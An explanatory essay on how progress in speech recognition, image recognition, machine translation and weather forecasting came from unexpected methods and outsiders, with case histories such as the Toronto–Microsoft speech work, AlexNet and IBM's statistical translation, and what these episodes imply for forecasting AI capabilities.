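# Why AI progress arrived from unexpected directions: surprises in speech, vision and translation, and what they mean for forecasting

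## What counts as a surprise, and the terms needed

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) divides into fields, each focused on a task such as transcribing speech, naming the objects in a photograph or translating a text. A field's specialists are the researchers who work mainly on its task. Since about 2010, several fields have advanced faster than their specialists expected, often through methods that newcomers brought from elsewhere. Other abilities have appeared in systems whose developers were building something else. These episodes bear on whom forecasters should ask, and what they should measure, to predict which capability will come next.

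Weather forecasting is a recent example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) computes its forecasts by simulating the physics of the atmosphere. In 2018 two of its researchers began to test programs that learn from past weather instead, but for some years such programs did no better than a very coarse version of the physical simulation. *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Centre at the time considered the problem interesting, but daily use so unlikely that working on it was "not a wise investment of ECMWF resources". Between February 2022 and April 2023, teams mostly at large technology companies (NVIDIA, Huawei, Google DeepMind) published systems that approached the Centre's scores, then systems that matched them, and finally systems the teams claimed were better. ECMWF staff ran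 Huawei's system and confirmed that it rivalled their own on the standard scores, although it made the winds of a 2023 cyclone too weak. *Data-driven weather models* (Clare, 2025), written on behalf of ECMWF staff, reports that the best learned models were more accurate and efficient than traditional methods.

### Pace, order and source

A surprise of pace is a capability that arrives much earlier or later than forecast. A surprise of source occurs when the decisive method, data, hardware or people come from outside the field that changes. The weather case has both. The people, method and hardware came from outside meteorology. The hardware was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for drawing images that performs many small calculations at once. But the data came from within meteorology. The newcomers trained their systems on ECMWF's own reconstruction of past weather, and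 each new forecast still started from conditions that ECMWF's physical model had computed.

A surprise of order occurs when machines succeed at a task thought harder before one thought easier. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes an early example in speech recognition. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge. To parse "fruit flies like a banana", a program would need a record that fruit flies exist. On that view, reliable transcription would have to wait until machines had a good deal of knowledge about the world. But by the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers were producing usable transcripts of continuous speech using statistics alone, while efforts to encode background knowledge had failed.

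The three kinds of surprise need different evidence. Showing that the pace was a surprise requires a forecast made before the event, preferably with a date and a probability. The evidence for ECMWF's low opinion of learned forecasts is an account its staff wrote afterwards. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues did make a forecast beforehand. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), they thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical weather models would become obsolete, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs. They gave no date, and a defender of the forecast could reply that the breakthroughs came the next year.

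When researchers measure a field's progress regularly, they can extend the past trend and use it in place of a forecast. This is called trend extrapolation. In 2018, the newcomer DeepMind won a biennial contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi compared that round's progress with the trend and estimated that it was about 1.8 times the recent average per round, though he warned that the average was based on only a few rounds.

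The order in which machines mastered two tasks counts as a surprise only if someone had ranked the tasks by difficulty before machines mastered either. Wilks's remark is weak evidence of such a surprise because he described what programs had in common and did not rank tasks.

One can identify a surprise of source without a forecast, by carefully tracing where the parts of a system came from. The answer is usually a matter of degree. DeepMind's protein system built on about seven years of academic work, and AlQuraishi thinks that an academic group reached one of the system's main ideas independently. The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. If meteorology includes the ECMWF researchers who tried learned forecasts in 2018, the method was already inside the field.

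Two more terms are related to "source". Method transfer means using a technique developed for one task on another. An untargeted capability is an ability that a model turns out to have but that its developers did not set out to train. It can arise without any outside team being involved.

### Speech, vision and translation around 2005

A speech recogniser in 2005 was built from separate parts. Software cut the sound into short frames and used a fixed recipe to turn each frame into a list of numbers. The designers of this step had decided which information in the sound wave to discard, and Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call it "highly engineered". The next part, the acoustic model, combined a hidden Markov model with a Gaussian mixture. The hidden Markov model represented each speech sound as a chain of states. It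 could stay in one state for several frames or move on quickly, so the same chain fitted slow and fast speakers. The Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves, gave the probability that a given state would produce the current frame.

A pronunciation dictionary then linked sounds to words, and a language model gave the probability of each string of words. The language model at that time was a table of counts of short word sequences. The recogniser searched for the words W that made the product P(sounds | W) × P(W) largest. Engineers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and curated the dictionary by hand. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) lists both practices among the design's drawbacks.

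Image recognition also put a hand-made front end before a trained back end. Researchers designed descriptors that summarised the pattern of light and dark in a small patch of the picture. The best known was SIFT (2004). Software pooled the descriptors from the whole image into one long list of numbers. Researchers then trained a classifier, commonly a support vector machine, on labelled pictures to find the boundary that best separated examples of one category from the rest. Training did not change the descriptors. Variants of this method still won the first two rounds of the ImageNet contest, in 2010 and 2011 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

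Translation systems with hand-written rules dated from the early 1970s, but by 2005 the successful newer approach was statistical. *From Feature to Paradigm* (Costa-jussà, 2018) describes its components. Software extracted a phrase table from parallel texts (sentences paired with human translations). The table listed short word sequences with their possible translations and a score for each. A language model of the target language scored fluency, and a reordering model scored changes of word order. According to *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018), the system multiplied the logarithm of each score by its own weight, added the results, and searched for the translation with the highest total.

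| | Speech recognition | Image recognition | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | Sound features, pronunciation dictionary | Image descriptors | Choice of component scores |
| Fitted to data | Markov model, Gaussian mixtures, language model | Classifier | Phrase table, reordering model, language model |
| Training material | Transcribed speech, text | Labelled photographs | Parallel texts, target-language text |
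| Measure | Word error rate | Top-5 error (from 2010) | BLEU |
| Typical conferences | Interspeech, ICASSP | ICCV, ECCV | ACL |

The researchers in these fields were as separate as their programs. Speech researchers had test collections such as TIMIT, a set of recordings. Vision researchers had the PASCAL VOC competition, held yearly from 2005, with 20 kinds of object, and translation researchers had their own software for aligning words. By the early 2010s, Haigh writes, AI research had spread over about a dozen specialised conferences, where two general ones had once dominated. The researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled in a 2021 thread, *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, that when he started about a decade earlier, one could not read papers across areas because the approaches were completely different.

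He exaggerates a little. Speech and translation both used language models, because IBM's speech group had applied its statistical methods to translation in the late 1980s. Newcomers with a general statistical method had therefore remade translation a generation before neural networks did.

### Neural networks, language models and the transformer

A neural network is a program made of many connected units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training on examples adjusts these weights. A network with more than one layer between input and output is called deep, which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

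Training starts from small random weights. The software runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. A procedure called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. The software then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process many times. A large network can also fit chance patterns in its training examples, a fault called overfitting, so researchers test it on examples they held back from training.

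This procedure is not specific to sound, pictures or words. According to Costa-jussà, the advantages of neural networks include needing no hand-designed features and adapting easily to new problems, while the drawbacks include the amounts of data and computation they require. Designers still choose the pattern of connections. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before.

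A language model, as the term is now used, is a system trained to predict the next word or word fragment in text. Nearly all are neural networks, and most now use the transformer, a design from 2017. Earlier designs typically combined nearby words first. A transformer connects every element of the input to every other, and training determines how much weight each connection gets in a given context (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Karpathy noted that the same design, which can be defined in about 200 lines of code, accepts patches of an image or pieces of speech just as well as words. A general-purpose model is a single model, trained on broad data, that people use for many tasks.

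### Measuring progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare systems. In speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please move our meeting with the bank to Friday morning" and the machine writes "please move meeting with the tank to a Friday morning". One word is missing ("our"), one is wrong ("tank") and one is added ("a"). That is three errors in ten spoken words, so the word error rate is 30 percent.

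If a better system cuts the error rate from 30 to 20 percent, the improvement is 10 percentage points in absolute terms and one third in relative terms. A later step from 3 to 2 percent is also a relative improvement of one third, but an absolute improvement of only one point. Speech researchers tend to quote relative figures. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) credits deep learning with reductions of more than 50 percent, which means that the number of errors more than halved.

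Top-5 error, the main ImageNet measure, is the share of images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph carries only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system that names the apple first has not really made a mistake. Russakovsky and colleagues found that allowing only one guess ranked the entries in the same order.

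The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points, or 9 percent in relative terms. (The comparison is rough because 321 of the 1,000 categories changed in between.) According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it fell from 3.57 percent in 2015 to 2.25 percent in 2017, a drop of only 1.3 points but 37 percent in relative terms. Progress therefore appears to slow down for a forecaster who extrapolates points and to speed up for one who extrapolates ratios, and the two may disagree on whether a result was a surprise of pace at all.

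BLEU, the standard translation score of the period, runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. It measures how many of the short word sequences in the machine's output also occur in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short. A good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the human one, and a point of BLEU does not correspond to any fixed number of mistakes. Developers nevertheless set the weights of their statistical systems to maximise BLEU, so it also affected how those systems translated.

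### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories are the richest evidence on how a surprise happened. They can show who had the method, what the specialists had already tried and what had been missing. But they are nearly useless for judging how often surprises happen, because historians and participants write up these cases for being surprising. If outsiders with a new method transformed five fields, the five histories would read the same whether the outsiders had entered six fields or a hundred.

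Some failed approaches are on record. In 1996, one textbook author thought artificial life, the study of self-reproducing programs, looked like a third main approach to AI, but Haigh reports that it fizzled. Hinton and colleagues recall that around 1990, neural networks with a single middle layer had some success in speech recognition, but not enough to compete seriously with Gaussian mixtures, and researchers kept them mainly as a source of extra features. A specialist who dismissed neural networks for speech recognition at that time would have been right for well over a decade.

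Scored forecasts come closer to showing how often surprises happen. Forecasters answer a list of questions before the outcomes are known, and the list includes events that arrive on time or never arrive. Afterwards anyone can count the misses, or grade the stated probabilities with a measure such as the Brier score. But forecasts cover only what somebody thought to ask, which excludes any untargeted capability that nobody imagined. Forecasters can therefore have a good record on such lists and still face large surprises outside them.

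It is hard to identify causes from either record because too much changed at once. Schultz and colleagues name three developments around 2010: GPUs, convolutional networks and large public datasets. In image recognition, these arrived almost together. Researchers can separate their effects by training otherwise identical systems with and without one ingredient, but results from small systems may not hold for large ones.

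Expectations have to come from theory in fields that have no such history yet. If specialists misjudge outside methods for some general reason, that reason should apply to the next field too. But most of the available theories came after the famous cases, from people who knew those cases well, so a theory's fit to speech or vision is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a field its author had not examined.

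## Case histories: speech and image recognition

Deep neural networks displaced the established method in speech recognition between 2009 and 2011, and in image recognition in 2012. Members of Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto took part in both changes, so the two cases are not fully independent and perhaps should not be counted as two surprises.

### The plateau in speech recognition

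The error rate of speech recognisers on ordinary conversation hardly changed during the 2000s. A Microsoft Research slide summarises the results of American government evaluations as "no improvement for 10+ years", at a word error rate of about 23 percent. In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published an essay on the death of speech recognition, arguing that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001". Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* relayed his argument but disagreed that the technology was dead. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, was harsher, calling the essay "poorly informed" for judging a working technology by the standard of a film computer. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since a product can be useful even when its error rate isn't falling.

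Specialists could still lower the error rate by using more data and computation. Hinton and colleagues list two recognisers that used Gaussian mixtures and were tested on Switchboard, a standard test of transcribing telephone calls. One learned from 309 hours of speech and had a word error rate of 27.4 percent. The other learned from 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker, and combined the results of several passes over the recording. Its error rate was 18.6 percent. A forecaster in 2009 could reasonably have expected slow gains of this kind to continue, each requiring more resources than the last.

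Speech researchers had already tried neural networks and dropped them. Dong Yu, a speech researcher at Microsoft, explains why in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), an article by a company writer. Once engineers learned to adjust Gaussian mixtures specifically to improve accuracy, a step called discriminative training, the mixtures outperformed neural networks on large vocabularies. Researchers had not tried a much larger network with many layers, because the computers and training procedures of the time were inadequate for it.

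### The Toronto experiment of 2009

Abdel-rahman Mohamed, a doctoral student in Toronto, already wanted to improve speech recognition when one of Hinton's lectures inspired him to try deep networks, according to the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*. The networks needed more computing power than ordinary processors could supply, so he and Hinton enlisted another student, George Dahl, who had worked out how to train networks on graphics cards made for computer games.

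In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton chose TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences small enough for many trial runs. The task was to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, and the phone error rate counts mistakes the same way as the word error rate. They trained their system on 462 speakers and tested it on 24 others. They cut the sound into 25-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and fed the network 11 frames at a time. The network then estimated the probability that the middle frame belonged to each of 183 classes, which represented three successive states for each of 61 phones.

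Networks with many layers had been hard to train from random weights. The group used a two-stage method that Hinton and others had published in 2006. The first stage, pretraining, used unlabelled sound. The bottom layer learned regularities in the frames, the next layer learned regularities in the bottom layer's output, and so on. In the second stage, backpropagation adjusted the whole network to predict the correct classes.

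The best network had a phone error rate of 23.0 percent, about 6 percent lower than the 24.4 percent of the best earlier method on the group's list. Adding a second layer improved the test score considerably, but adding layers beyond the fourth did not improve it further.

In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall that Toronto's network was only slightly better than the best existing single system, which speech specialists had built on a detailed model of how speech sounds develop over time. They add that the Toronto method relied on "a lot of intuitive guesses". At about the same time, other researchers achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT by applying the best techniques from large-vocabulary recognition. The best Gaussian-mixture result that Hinton and colleagues list for the test is an error rate of 21.7 percent,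 which is lower than Toronto's first figure.

Mohamed and Dahl presented their work that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS. Dahl recalled that many participants were excited, but that there was also "a lot of healthy skeptical concern" about whether the gains would carry over to realistic tasks. That concern was reasonable, because improvements on TIMIT had not always carried over before, as Hinton and colleagues acknowledge. Dahl also spoke of initial resistance among speech researchers, but not all of them resisted. Yu and his colleague Li Deng, both speech specialists, had organized the workshop with Hinton.

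A machine-learning group outside Toronto also tried deep networks on sound. In *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, Lee, Pham and colleagues (2009) applied them to speech and other recordings and noted that hardly anyone had studied them for this purpose. If Mohamed had not heard that lecture, someone else would probably have brought deep networks to speech within a few years.

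### What the network replaced and what it left alone

Microsoft invited both students to internships in 2010. In the recogniser that came out of this collaboration, a deep network replaced the Gaussian mixture that had scored how well a frame of sound fitted each state of the hidden Markov model. The rest of the old design stayed, including the hidden Markov model itself, the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search for the best string of words.

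Training also depended on the old system. A Gaussian-mixture recogniser first labelled each frame of transcribed recordings with its state. The network then learned to predict these labels from a window of 11 frames. The Microsoft team found that labels from a more accurate recogniser produced a more accurate network.

One step of arithmetic joined the new part to the old ones. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of a frame given a state, while the network supplies the probability of a state given the frame. Bayes' rule connects them:

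P(frame | state) = P(state | frame) × P(frame) / P(state)

P(frame) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The software only had to divide the network's output for each state by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.40 and one state of the sound "t" a probability of 0.02. If silence makes up 40 percent of the training frames and the "t" state 0.1 percent, their scores are 1 and 20. The frame is then much stronger evidence for the "t" state, although silence had the higher raw probability.

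The specialists supplied the other decisive idea. A "t" sounds different after an "s" than before an "r", so speech engineers had long divided each phone according to its neighbours and then merged the variants that sounded alike, which left thousands of units called senones. Earlier deep networks had predicted plain phones. After discussions with Deng and their manager, Alex Acero, Yu proposed predicting the senones directly. Frank Seide, of Microsoft's laboratory in Asia, told Chang that people had commonly assumed that a network could not learn hundreds or thousands of senones.

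The team tested the idea on voice searches from mobile phones, using 24 hours of training speech and 761 senones. The share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2 to 30.4 percent, a relative reduction of 16 percent. Networks that predicted context-independent phones instead of senones did clearly worse.

Toronto contributed the system's deep network, the pretraining and the skill with graphics cards, and Microsoft's specialists contributed the senones, the search software and the recordings.

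### The Switchboard result

Yu presented the work to Microsoft's Asian laboratory in October 2010, and Seide joined the project to test it on Switchboard. Seide hoped for a relative gain of 16 to 20 percent, about what had been achieved on voice search. Training took about 20 days, and every few hours he tested the latest, slightly better model. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported that the word error rate had fallen from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a relative cut of 33 percent. Trained on about 300 hours of speech, the network matched an elaborate Gaussian-mixture system trained on 2,000 hours.

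Chang writes that one of the team's networks had more than 66 million connections, the most in any speech recognition network until then. The network that produced the 18.5 percent result was smaller, with 45.1 million weights according to Hinton and colleagues. The team had set about two thirds of these weights to zero.

They also report how individual parts of the system affected its error rate on the same test. A network with a single middle layer and no view of neighbouring frames did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, with an error rate of 29.4 percent. Adding five frames on each side lowered it to 25.7 percent. A network with seven middle layers and roughly the same total number of weights reached 19.6 percent, and better labels for the training frames lowered that to 18.6 percent. Depth therefore reduced the error rate by about six points at nearly equal size, and the neighbouring frames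 reduced it by almost four.

Pretraining, the new step in the 2009 method, contributed less than one point. Deng and colleagues report that it is unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech, as long as the random starting weights have the right scale. Much of what neural networks lacked in the 1990s was therefore labelled data, fast chips and well-scaled starting weights.

Some of the specialists' refinements lost their value too. Gaussian mixtures work best when the numbers describing a frame are roughly independent of one another, so engineers had added a step to make them so. On TIMIT, the best deep network without this step had an error rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the best one with it.

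By 2012, Microsoft, Google and IBM had compared the two methods on five large tasks.

| Task | Hours of speech for the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with deep network | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more speech) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
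| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The network performed better in all five comparisons, but its best-known gain, on Switchboard, was also the largest. Someone who knew only that result would overestimate the gains in the other four.

Deep networks were at first too slow for live speech recognition. They use nearly all their weights for every frame, and one network needed 1.6 seconds of computing for each second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights less precisely and using special instructions on ordinary processors, or to 0.066 seconds with a graphics card. Google put a deep network into the voice search of its Android 4.1 phones. Microsoft did the same for its own phones, and Knies reports in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* that the service became twice as fast while its word error rate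 fell by 15 percent.

Forecasting became easier after the first large result. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues predicted that the gap between the two methods would keep widening for some time, and it did. The following year, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) reported a relative reduction in errors of over 40 percent on Switchboard.

### A dataset and a chip made for other purposes

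In image recognition, the missing ingredients came from people who had no plans for neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, a vision researcher, began work on the ImageNet collection at Princeton in 2007. Her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, held 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. She had noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied training sets, and she wanted a collection on the scale of the 30,000 or so kinds of object that the vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated a person recognises. She went through WordNet, a large database of English words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things.

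Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* draws on Li's memoir to describe what followed. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and others doubted that the programs of the day could make use of so many pictures. Candidate pictures were easy to find with an image search, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take university students more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, reduced the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images.

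When the collection was ready in 2009, the main vision conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then turned part of it into the yearly contest, with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and fewer in 2011. The old methods won both times with little improvement, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right. These two rounds show that the large dataset did very little for the old methods.

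Nvidia made graphics processors for computer games, and in 2006 it announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use these processors for other calculations. A programmer splits a large job into short programs that run at the same time on the chip's many small processing units. This suits neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another's results. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was thinking of scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration.

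Few people wanted CUDA at first. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008, though most shares fell that year. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. In 2009 Hinton wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards. He asked for a free one, but the company refused.

### AlexNet

Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the 2012 contest with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. They trained it on two Nvidia cards with 512 processing units each, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, according to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts. Every other team that year got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

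Convolutional networks were an old design. Yann LeCun had worked with Hinton in Toronto before moving to Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed them for reading handwritten digits. Banks used them on cheques, and at one point the system read more than 10 percent of those deposited in the United States. When LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, the results were poor.

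A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many. Understanding AI finds few other differences between their architectures. LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough and nobody had enough labelled pictures.

This surprise is hard to trace to a single source. The dataset came from vision researchers, and so did the convolutional network, if reading digits counts as image recognition. In that sense, the vision specialists of 2012 were overtaken largely by an older method from their own field. But the chips came from the games industry, and the people who combined the dataset, network and chips worked on neural networks in general.

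In a comment below the Understanding AI article, one reader concluded in the specialists' favour that the components did not work on their own, only in combination. The record supports this fairly well. Neural networks had failed on complex images while data and computing power were scarce, and plentiful data had brought only small gains without neural networks. The specialists' mistake was to assume that networks a thousand times larger would also fail, which nobody had been able to test.

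### How far AlexNet broke the trend

AI Impacts tried to express the jump in years of normal progress. Only two contests had been held before, so the trend was based on a single change, the drop of 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet beat the 2011 winner by 9.4 points, which would have taken almost four years at that rate. It took one year, so the result came about three years early.

The estimate of how early AlexNet arrived depends on the trend assumed. If the error rate shrinks by the same ratio each year, AlexNet was four years early. If the number of images per mistake grows by the same amount each year, it was six years early. AI Impacts considers both assumptions more plausible than a constant yearly drop in percentage points, because cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. All three estimates fall short of the project's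 ten-year threshold for a large break.

AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous", and even if one settles on a shape, the results are sensitive to small changes in the data. The categories changed between the two rounds, so the gain of 2.4 points is uncertain. If the gain had been 1.4 points, the calculation in points would put AlexNet almost six years early, compared with less than two years for a gain of 3.4 points.

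A comparison with AlexNet's rivals is more informative. They had the same images and the same deadline, and they had about the same error rates as the 2011 winner. This shows that the new method had a large advantage, without assuming anything about the trend, but it doesn't show how long the field would have taken to find the method without AlexNet.

### Who expected it

Hinton was right that neural networks would eventually succeed, but he had not predicted when, and progress came faster than he expected. He had worked on them since the 1970s and kept to his view through two periods when most researchers lost interest. The journalist Steven Witt, quoted in Understanding AI, reports that the quality of the 2009 speech results surprised even Hinton.

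LeCun was in the audience when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012. According to the journalist Cade Metz, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", then added, "This is proof." The word "proof" suggests that he already believed what the result showed. But he said this after seeing the result, so it doesn't count as a forecast, and no dated prediction by him from before 2012 has been found.

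Li, by contrast, believed that more data would bring progress. She was right, but she did not expect neural networks to be the method that used it. In her memoir she writes that she and most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact".

Some speech specialists resisted deep learning, while Yu and Deng sought out the Toronto group before there was a large result. Even supporters expected too little, since Seide hoped for little more than half the gain he got. Yu told Knies that deep learning had attracted little attention before the Microsoft work because researchers had tested it only on small tasks.

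Speech researchers did put forecasts on record, but these were about timing. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reports regular surveys that asked them to name the year in which each of a list of future scenarios would come true. The answers can show whether progress was faster or slower than they expected, but not whether anyone expected deep networks, because they don't cover methods.

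Judging by its reply to Hinton, Nvidia foresaw little about neural networks. But Huang was right in his broader expectation that scientists would find uses for cheap parallel computing.

AlexNet was more predictable than the speech results, at least for someone who followed both fields. The Switchboard paper, published in August 2011, fourteen months before the Florence conference, showed that a deep network on graphics cards could beat a well-tuned specialist system by a wide margin, given enough labelled data. By then ImageNet offered more than a million labelled pictures. Few vision researchers would have seen the paper, because it appeared at a speech conference, but the Toronto group was working on both tasks in the same laboratory.

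In 2013 Deng and colleagues went further and wrote that the lessons from speech would probably apply to many other tasks, including language processing. They named no specific task or date, but they were broadly right.

### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

The 2011 design was temporary. In the following years researchers moved to end-to-end recognition, which Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues surveyed in 2023. In this approach a single network turns sound into text, without the hidden Markov model or the handmade pronunciation dictionary. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, expected accuracy in general to change less dramatically in the 2020s than in the decade before. *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?* argues that claims of human parity in speech recognition did not appear to hold in real applications, especially for non-native speakers.

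The language model has changed its place in the system. Instead of multiplying the scores of two separately trained models, a common end-to-end design estimates the probability of the text directly, one word fragment at a time:

P(W | sounds) = P(w₁ | sounds) × P(w₂ | w₁, sounds) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, sounds) × …

Each factor is a language model's usual prediction, except that the input also includes the recording. Developers can still train a second language model on text alone and add its weighted score when the recogniser compares possible transcripts. This helps with names and technical terms that rarely occur in transcribed speech.

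Some speech recognisers from 2025 and 2026 go further and are built around a large language model already trained on a great deal of text. A separate network, the audio encoder, converts the recording into lists of numbers like those the language model uses internally for word fragments. Developers then train the combined system on transcribed speech until the language model produces the correct transcript from these numbers. They still use smaller designs without a large language model when text must appear while the person is speaking or when the software must run on a phone.

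A speech recogniser with a strong language model can fill an unclear passage, or even a silence, with a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. This new kind of error is harder for a reader to spot than the errors of older recognisers, which often produced an odd sentence when they got a word wrong.

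## Case histories: machine translation

Newcomers to machine translation have changed its methods three times. Around 1990, speech researchers at IBM used statistics in place of hand-written rules. Between 2013 and 2016, neural-network researchers developed systems that displaced the statistical ones. Since about 2023, general-purpose language models have overtaken most systems built only to translate. Translation specialists adopted the two later methods within two or three years, but IBM's method took more than a decade to spread.

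### IBM's statistical method, 1988 to 1993

IBM's speech group, led by Frederick Jelinek, built recognisers that searched for the words W with the largest product P(sounds | W) × P(W). In *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (1988), Peter Brown, Robert Mercer, Jelinek and others proposed translating in the same way. They treated a French sentence as an English one that something had scrambled on its way to the page. Engineers call such a process a noisy channel, after a telephone line that distorts a message. Translating then means working out the most probable original. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an English sentence e given the French sentence f is

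P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to find the e with the largest product P(e) × P(f | e). A language model supplies P(e), which is high for good English. A translation model supplies P(f | e), which is high if the French words are likely renderings of the English ones. Here is how three candidates for "maison bleue" might score, with invented probabilities:

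| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue house | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 160 |
| house blue | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 3 |
| white house | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.04 |

The program chooses "blue house" over "house blue", which follows the French word order but is bad English, and "white house", which is common English but a poor match for the French. Keeping the language model separate from the translation model helps because engineers can train the language model on English text alone, which is much more plentiful than translations.

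The group estimated word translations without a dictionary, using pairs of sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Suppose the only pairs are "the house" / "la maison" and "the flower" / "la fleur". At first, each English word in a pair gets an equal share of the credit for each French word beside it. Adding up the shares gives "the" a probability of 1/2 of producing "la", and 1/4 each for "maison" and "fleur", because "la" occurs beside "the" twice. "House" is still equally likely to produce "la" or "maison".

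In the next round, "house" gets two thirds of the credit for "maison", because its probability of producing that word is 1/2, twice the 1/4 for "the". The probability that "the" produces "la" then rises to 3/5, and the probability that "house" produces "maison" rises to 4/7. With further rounds, both probabilities approach 1.

In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and his colleagues tested a small system on 73 French sentences. They judged 48 percent of the translations acceptable. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the human translations from scratch. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Mercer and two colleagues, 1993) described five models of increasing detail. The simplest ignores word order. Later ones account for factors such as how many French words an English word tends to produce. "Not",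 for example, usually becomes "ne … pas".

Most linguists and translation researchers were hostile. A reviewer of the 1988 paper wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference published the paper anyway. Pierre Isabelle, a translation researcher who heard Brown speak that year, recalled that people in the audience shook their heads and grunted in disbelief.

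The reviewer was referring to Warren Weaver, a mathematician who suggested in 1949 treating a Russian text as English in code. The idea had led nowhere, but in 1950 nobody had millions of words of translated text in electronic form, or a computer that could process them. Vision specialists later made a similar mistake when they concluded from neural networks' failure at a small scale that the method itself didn't work.

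Yorick Wilks, who had noted in 1977 how heavily AI language programs relied on knowledge, had a better argument. In *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994) he compared IBM's statistics to the stone in the folk tale, where the soup's taste comes from the vegetables people add later. He thought that pure statistics would stall and that further gains would come from the linguistic knowledge IBM was adding. American government tests gave him some support at the time. IBM's system wrote more fluent English than Systran, an older rule-based system, but conveyed the meaning less accurately. In the long run he was mostly wrong, because the statistical systems that won improved mainly by translating short phrases instead of single words and by learning from more text.

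Statistical translation was slow to replace rules. Brown and Mercer left for a hedge fund in 1993, and few outsiders could rebuild their system until a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University produced free software for it in 1999. Google moved its translation service from rules to statistics in 2006 and 2007, almost twenty years after the first paper. A linguist who predicted in 1988 that statistics would not replace rules within ten years would have been right.

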